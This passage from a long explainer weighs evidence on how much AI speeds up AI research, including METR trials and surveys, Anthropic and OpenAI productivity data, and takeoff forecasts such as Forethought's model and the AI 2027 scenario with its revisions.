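| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Overall gain if it becomes instantaneous |
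|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Checking the agents' work reduces the gain further. If reviewing their code takes 10% of the original working time, the speedup falls from 1.56 to 1.35. The last row shows why forecasters disagree so sharply about the final stages of automation. When people still do a tenth of the work, halving their share can nearly double the speed.

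The calculation assumes that the researcher does the same mix of work as before. But people do more of whatever has become faster, for example by writing extra tests or trying more variants of an experiment. If coding and other work substitute for each other as in the Cobb–Douglas function, a tenfold speedup of 40% of the work multiplies output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The gain from faster coding therefore depends on how useful additional code is, which is hard to observe directly.

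### Trials that compare work with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid much of this guesswork. In METR's first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on software tasks, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a small group of experts, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between participants' perceived and measured speed is more durable evidence, because it reflects how well people judge their own speed. But part of that gap came from inexperience with AI, which is less of a problem at an AI company today.

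METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but came to distrust the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably report how long each task had taken.

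When METR (2026) surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This biases the estimated time saving downwards. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six and 80% on four. Across all ten, AI saves 38% of the time. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI helps with most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. METR therefore considers its new estimate a likely lower bound.

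METR's (2026) analysis of session transcripts has the opposite bias. Amy Deng took 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven METR staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng compared this with the time people spent. By this estimate, the tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR describes the method as a way to find an upper bound on time savings, because the sessions cover only work that people chose to give to an agent, including work they might never have done by hand.

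METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusal problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that adapts a trained model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

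This design compares one model with the next, which is closer to what the condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires than a comparison with no AI. But the study was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear numerical goal. The 1.8 is also a ratio of human hours, so it doesn't show whether the Fable 5 group used more compute.

### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover work that trials can't. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it, and the value of their work, meaning how much more useful it was to their team. Using an agent to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may save a day of work but add little value if the dashboard barely matters to the project.

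The median answer in METR's survey was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Looking back, respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. They may have been trying to give consistent answers, and they were not a representative sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and about 70% of participants were paid.

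METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that the staff corrected their answers because they remembered the 2025 trial, though their work may also differ from that of other respondents.

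The figures that Anthropic's staff report have risen much faster:

| Model that staff were using | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | fewer than 20 people | 2 times (median) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 130 people in a Slack poll | about 4 times (median) |
| Claude Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | informal polls | about 6 times |
| Best internal model (October 2026) | informal polls and interviews | about 12 times (average) |

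The last two figures come from METR's November assessment, as reported by The Indian Express. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

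*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one literal reading of the April figure. On this reading, Anthropic would gain as much from its AI systems as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Redwood Research would expect transformative AI much sooner if that were true.

In February 2026, Amodei thought that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15–20%, while the median employee reported being twice as productive. The two figures measure different things, because overall progress also depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a formula that raises labour to the power 0.55. With that formula, a 15–20% overall gain corresponds to researchers being about 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive, so staff were overestimating their productivity by a factor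 of about 1.5.

The 2025 trial gives a similar factor. Developers who thought they needed 20% less time but needed 20% more overestimated their speed 1.5-fold. Dividing Anthropic's later self-reports by 1.5 would lower them from 4 to about 2.7 and from 12 to 8. Nobody knows whether this factor stays the same as the gains grow. It could easily increase, because employees who no longer do a task by hand lose their sense of how long it used to take. But a constant error could not explain a rise from 2 to 12 in eight months, so some of that rise is probably real.

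### Eight times as much code

Records of people's output don't depend on their memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the METR note *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Thomas Kwa (2026) uses this figure to estimate how much more research each person does. He warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With the Cobb–Douglas function, output per researcher is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or 2.83. Surprisingly, this multiplier hardly changes when he varies σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work.

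| σ between coding and other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

When σ is low, extra code is not very useful, so researchers move their time to other work. They could still have produced 8 times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, and that frees a lot of time. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the extra code. The two effects almost cancel. To a first approximation, the result differs from 2.83 in proportion to

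(ln M)²/2 − ln M

where M is the increase in code. This is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M equal to e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to lie very near that point, and the estimate would depend more on σ if the figure were 3 or 20.

The data also count against the assumption behind the 1.56 in the coding example, which is that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, code output could at most double, because even instant coding would free only the half of their time they used to spend coding. An eightfold increase means either that the proportions are flexible or that many of the extra lines are worth little.

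Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's new code is padded to the same degree, the real increase would be 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and estimates a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times per researcher. Researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun, or building tools they would not have bothered with before.

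Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Padding alone is unlikely to explain this, because AI already wrote most of the code when the rise began. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Staff had reported 4 times a few months earlier, but their answer also included help with work other than coding.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

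Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview put the overall speedup "well short of" a doubling. Kwa argues that this fits his estimate, because research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers makes research 1.77 times as fast with the same stock of chips, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

Kwa finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that watches only for an AI-driven doubling would not raise the alarm until AI had automated more than 90% of coding. Growing compute also speeds up research in the meantime. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the gain per researcher reached 3.5, research would run 5.1 times as fast.

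Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the pace of progress to estimate the gain per researcher. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so she infers that algorithms have improved perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of those numbers. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the required gain to about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff report.

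The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. With Greenblatt's exponent instead of hers, the range before the last adjustment is 3.5 to 7.4 times. If labour had a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's spending suggest, the same range would be 8 to 27 times. A self-reported gain of 6 or 20 times would have fitted some version of the calculation equally well. The calculation does show that a 12-fold gain per researcher would be consistent with overall progress only doubling.

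### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what agents do inside an AI company. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

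OpenAI's researchers gave agents much more work over the course of 2026. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. An agent's workday may produce a week of human work or only failed attempts, so the 3.1 ratio measures input and not the productivity gain.

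The output measures are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that period. Researchers asked fewer questions in an internal support channel, apparently because agents now solve many technical problems for them. Planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck.

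OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would need and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

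Ramez Naam (2026), a science fiction writer known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's data are evidence of a weak feedback loop. He reads the success rates on real research tasks as roughly flat, while benchmark scores rose sharply. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which would put the product in the three-factor condition at about 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 1. He adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

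No one has publicly rebutted Naam's estimate in detail. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, calls himself agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. OpenAI says that success rates generally increased, which differs from Naam's reading. Even a flat success rate could hide large gains, for two reasons.

The first is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, and a task's length in human hours captures only part of its difficulty. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and more complex tasks. An agent could therefore become much more useful while its success rate within each length group barely changed. The success rates could also overstate how reliable the agents are, because OpenAI scored only tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and those are probably the easier ones to check.

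The second is that an intervention may take very little time. If a researcher steers an agent through an eight-hour task in three 10-minute sessions, they spend only half an hour on it, a 16-fold saving. But if they have to follow the agent's work closely to know when to step in, the saving could disappear. OpenAI has published how often people intervene but not how long they spend on it, which would do more to settle the disagreement.

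## The main forecasts compared

Forecasters have to combine estimates of the return to research, chip supply and agents' reliability to predict the date or pace of AI progress. The best-known forecasts differ in what they hold fixed. Some let compute grow and calculate when AI will take over research. Others assume that AI has just taken over research, freeze the stock of chips, and calculate how fast software would improve from there.

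### Models that start from compute

Several later models follow the design of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where readers can change the settings.

Davidson used the computation in a human brain to estimate the training compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assumed a gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of them and the amount needed to automate them all. At each step of the model, the amount of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running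 AI workers. A version of the Jones equation calculates how much this research improves software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the tasks.

The size of the gap determines how long partial automation lasts. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers cross a 100-fold gap in a little under two years and a 10,000-fold gap in nearly four, not counting any help from AI. The brain-based estimate sets the end of the gap, so a tenfold error in it shifts the date of full automation by about 11 months at the same growth rate.

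Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also bases its estimate of the compute needed for AGI on the brain, but it places the research loop inside a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips, which the model divides between training and inference. Expanding production capacity quickly costs extra, so chip supply can't jump when demand does. Scarce compute therefore makes growth more expensive but doesn't cap it. The median settings give AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither model's creators claim it handles the period after full automation well.

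### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates that later period without predicting its date. The scenario begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. The AI systems match human researchers by assumption, so the scenario doesn't include unreliable agents.

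Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing its settings at random from ranges. Three settings matter most:

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. It ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers gave guesses that imply a 10-fold speed-up when they estimated the total directly, and 28-fold when they estimated each source of gains separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker systems will probably have found the easiest improvements already.
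- **The return to research (r)** ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and post-training adds further gains. They then cut it to 1.2, because the company's compute no longer grows and returns should worsen by 2030.
- **The distance to the limits of software** ranges from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. They assume that training the first such system takes about 10,000 times as many operations as a human lifetime of learning. They also guess that AI could eventually learn 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficiently as a person.

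As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily towards zero. With the median settings, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, or a little under two years' worth of progress, and the acceleration ends.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57% chance that at least three years of overall progress would happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. They assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress at its usual pace.

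The table compares their results with a simpler calculation, in which the initial software speed-up stays constant. Three years of progress in one year then requires a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under their range.

| Overall progress | Probability in the simulation | Probability if the initial speed-up stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
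| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds because it speeds progress up in some runs and slows it down in others, and the effects roughly cancel. The two best-known results therefore depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes in the last two rows.

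Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. If the true value is lower, the initial speed-up would be smaller. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress could easily be 3 times as fast over a year, and that it won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm.

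### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected slower progress. By the time it was published, he had already moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

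The authors estimated when coding would be automated by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Their median settings gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and September 2028 if the trend stays exponential. They then listed milestones from there to superintelligence, and estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each one alone and how much AI would speed them up. They held compute fixed in this part, and each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

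The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with a model that has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher and makes the rest unnecessary.
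3. AI improves itself without human help, until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of momentum and needs more chips.

The model includes the leading company's compute and staff, both of which grow more slowly over time. Once coding takes little labor, compute for experiments limits progress, so further gains come mainly from better research taste. The model accounts for reliability by using METR's 80% time horizon.

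With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model put coding automation in December 2031, five years later than the old model's date of January 2027. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had overlooked that software gets harder to improve, and a bug had inflated the speed-up. New parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and adding experiment compute to the model each accounted for about one more year.

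The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters as much. Kokotajlo expects each doubling to come more easily than the last. When he assumed a steady exponential, his forecast for coding automation moved back five years, to 2034. A steady exponential with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030.

The new model also gave a lower probability of a fast takeoff. In the median run, improvements in research taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The doubling time shrinks in 38% of runs, and in 17% it shrinks at least as steeply as in *AI 2027*. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of coding automation. He raised it to 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips.

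### The 2026 revisions

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August he and his colleagues no longer trusted the time horizon as their only guide, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures, the leading company's revenue and the uplift AI gives programmers.

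Their simplest uplift calculation extrapolates the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, so a programmer who works twice as fast has a gain of 1. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow 19-fold, or 4.25 doublings, which takes 21 months and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A starting uplift of 1.3 would delay this to early 2029, and a doubling time of 3.5 months would bring it forward to late 2027. Much of the evidence for these inputs comes from Anthropic's staff surveys.

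Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date. But he chose the settings for all of them, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The dates varied far more between forecasters than between methods. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070.

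Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed all their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and its guess that AI causes about 80% of the increase. They conclude that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Their August model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of AI's early contribution in 2025, and now had evidence that they had lowered it too far.

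They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
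| Run the August model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

The last row of the table is fragile because it uses only the few runs that match an observation. When so few match, either an unlikely combination of settings was right or the model is wrong, and filtering the runs helps only in the first case. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They found that the date moves later if they keep only the runs that had a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because those runs accelerate less steeply than the average matching run.

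Most of the methods also rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR would not be surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a 1.24-fold speedup. That is within the 1.15- to 1.3-fold range that thezvi says Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. A speedup that small would hardly justify moving a forecast by three years.

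In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi thinks the change is in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Inputs and results

| Forecast | Compute | Algorithmic progress | Reliability | Result | Assumption that moves the result most |
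|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Grows with spending and better chips | AI does a rising share of research tasks | No separate input | AGI in 2040 | Growth of compute and algorithms |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Grows, but rapid expansion costs extra | Research on software and hardware raises efficiency | No separate input | AGI in 2034 | Compute needed for AGI |
| Forethought, 2025 | Fixed | Jumps 2- to 32-fold, then follows r | AI matches human researchers | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one, 18% chance of 10 | Initial speed-up |
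| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Fixed during takeoff | Human research time, shortened by AI | Time horizon | Superintelligence about a year after coding automation | AI's help before full automation |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Grows more slowly over time | Depends on experiments and research taste | 80% time horizon | Coding automation in December 2031 | AI's help before full automation, and the shape of the time-horizon trend |
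| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Grows more slowly over time | Only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | Productivity gains at AI companies | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

None of these forecasts includes rival developers running the same experiments in secret. Davidson's 2023 model includes competition only through spending. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes the pauses and caps that governments and companies are discussing.

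Forethought holds total compute fixed but lets research labour substitute for it fairly well, while the AI Futures Project lets compute grow but makes experiments the main constraint after coding. Neither forecast settles how far thinking can replace experiments, because Forethought assumes the answer and the AI Futures Project largely estimates it from interviews and surveys.

### What panels of forecasters expect

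Other forecasts come from asking people for probabilities. In METR's August 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

Forethought's 57% for three years of progress in one is much higher than these figures, but it applies only after AI has automated research. If a tripling can happen only after full automation, and then has a 57% chance, the experts' 20% implies a 35% chance of full automation in time, and the superforecasters' 8% implies a 14% chance. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about when AI will automate research rather than what happens afterward.

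The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expects a much later date than the AI Futures Project for a similar milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Automating all white-collar work is nearly as demanding, and Lifland and colleagues give that a 35–65% chance before 2028.

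Part of the two-decade gap comes from a difference in the questions, because panel members can allow for regulation, accidents and wars, which the AI Futures Project sets aside. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The panel also answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so its next survey will show how much that evidence changes the views of people outside the field.

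In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI development. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date falls between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's, but it depends on extending trends in task length, which brings uncertainty about reliability.

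The people who expect the fastest progress form a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's assessment was the most influential new evidence behind their alarm. It also reports that even in this circle, most people expect extreme risks within a few years, not months. When several of them shorten their forecasts after reading the same document, their agreement counts as roughly one piece of evidence.

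### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made dated numerical predictions that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each one for pace. A score of 1 means that events were on schedule, and 0.5 means that they were moving half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

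The February result depends on how the scores are averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider this method worse.

Lifland and Kokotajlo convert the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the pace. *AI 2027* placed coding automation 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. At 90% of the scenario's pace, coding automation would take 1.94 years and arrive around March 2027. At 58%, it would take about 3 years and arrive in April 2028. This assumes a constant pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to reduce it, and help from AI would raise it.

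The scenario's descriptions of events had a mixed record. The authors consider its account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The scenario placed China's best models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months. But China's government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and leading American companies are not yet secure against AI agents. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

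Lifland and colleagues have since calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the same group had scored AI's uplift to research well behind the scenario's other measures. The change shows how unstable the estimates are for the quantity that matters most to the forecast. It doesn't show how quickly the uplift rose, because the figures use different data and definitions.

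In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at work inside companies instead of benchmarks and reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Naam, the length of task that agents complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. A forecast can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress in usefulness.

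Panels and compute-based models have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Davidson also moved his 2040 date earlier after seeing the data. Neither case shows that the AGI forecast itself was too late, since progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the remaining tasks.

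Some older forecasts look impressive in hindsight, but people remember the predictions that seem to be coming true and forget the rest. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec, using a similar brain-based method, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then moved the date to 2040.

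Revisions to a forecast give a rough idea of its uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 in August, and by late 2026 he again expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but his dates moved by almost three years and back within two years. Any single date could be off by at least that much.

Grading *AI 2027* tests its predictions about benchmarks, spending and the early use of AI, but it can't yet test the takeoff forecast, because no company has automated all its research. The scenario doesn't give probabilities, so grading it can't show whether its authors are well calibrated. The authors also chose the predictions and the scoring method, so an outside grader might estimate a different pace.

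The forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check if the companies disclose enough to show whether they have a superhuman AI researcher. But the forecasts assume development continues at full speed. If companies or governments slow it down, a missed date won't show whether the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

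## Whether AI progress has already sped up

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are based largely on METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. People outside Anthropic can check only part of that finding, because it depends on models the company has not released.

### What outsiders can measure

Public data show a clear speedup that began around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's index has risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 revision of its task collection, estimates that METR's time horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Growing tenfold takes 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold, so each recent year has brought about two years of progress at the older rate.

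This speedup began before AI systems did much research, so it probably had another cause. The post links it to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving chips from other kinds of training. A second tenfold increase would take nearly all of its training compute, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic still put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year, so any slowdown had hardly begun.

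The public record for 2026 is harder to interpret. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a one-time jump and otherwise left the rate of progress unchanged. Over a short period, a jump can look like an acceleration. For example, if an index normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds 5 more, the index gains 20 points that year, or 1.33 times the old rate, but only 15 the next year.

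Revenue has a similar problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company starts with $100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up. The total would keep growing faster than before only if Anthropic could sustain its rate as the larger company, and Todd considers whether it can to be the crucial question.

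### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had evidence that outsiders lack. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that donations fund METR and that it called its access to internal data "unprecedented".

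The most important data came from three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR also included an unreleased model from 2022. METR scored the models on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

The new models continued the steeper line after Mythos, which made the jump explanation much less plausible. thezvi traces how the speedup estimates rose as Anthropic added models. The estimate was 1.5 or more in the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's assessment. Infobae reports that METR attributed the difference from the Haiku figure to data on newer, unreleased models. All three figures are updates of one measurement, so they don't independently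 confirm each other.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

METR's main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for random scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. METR also tried other reasonable choices in the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that these gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR gives a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3.

The table applies to each estimate METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the increase in pace.

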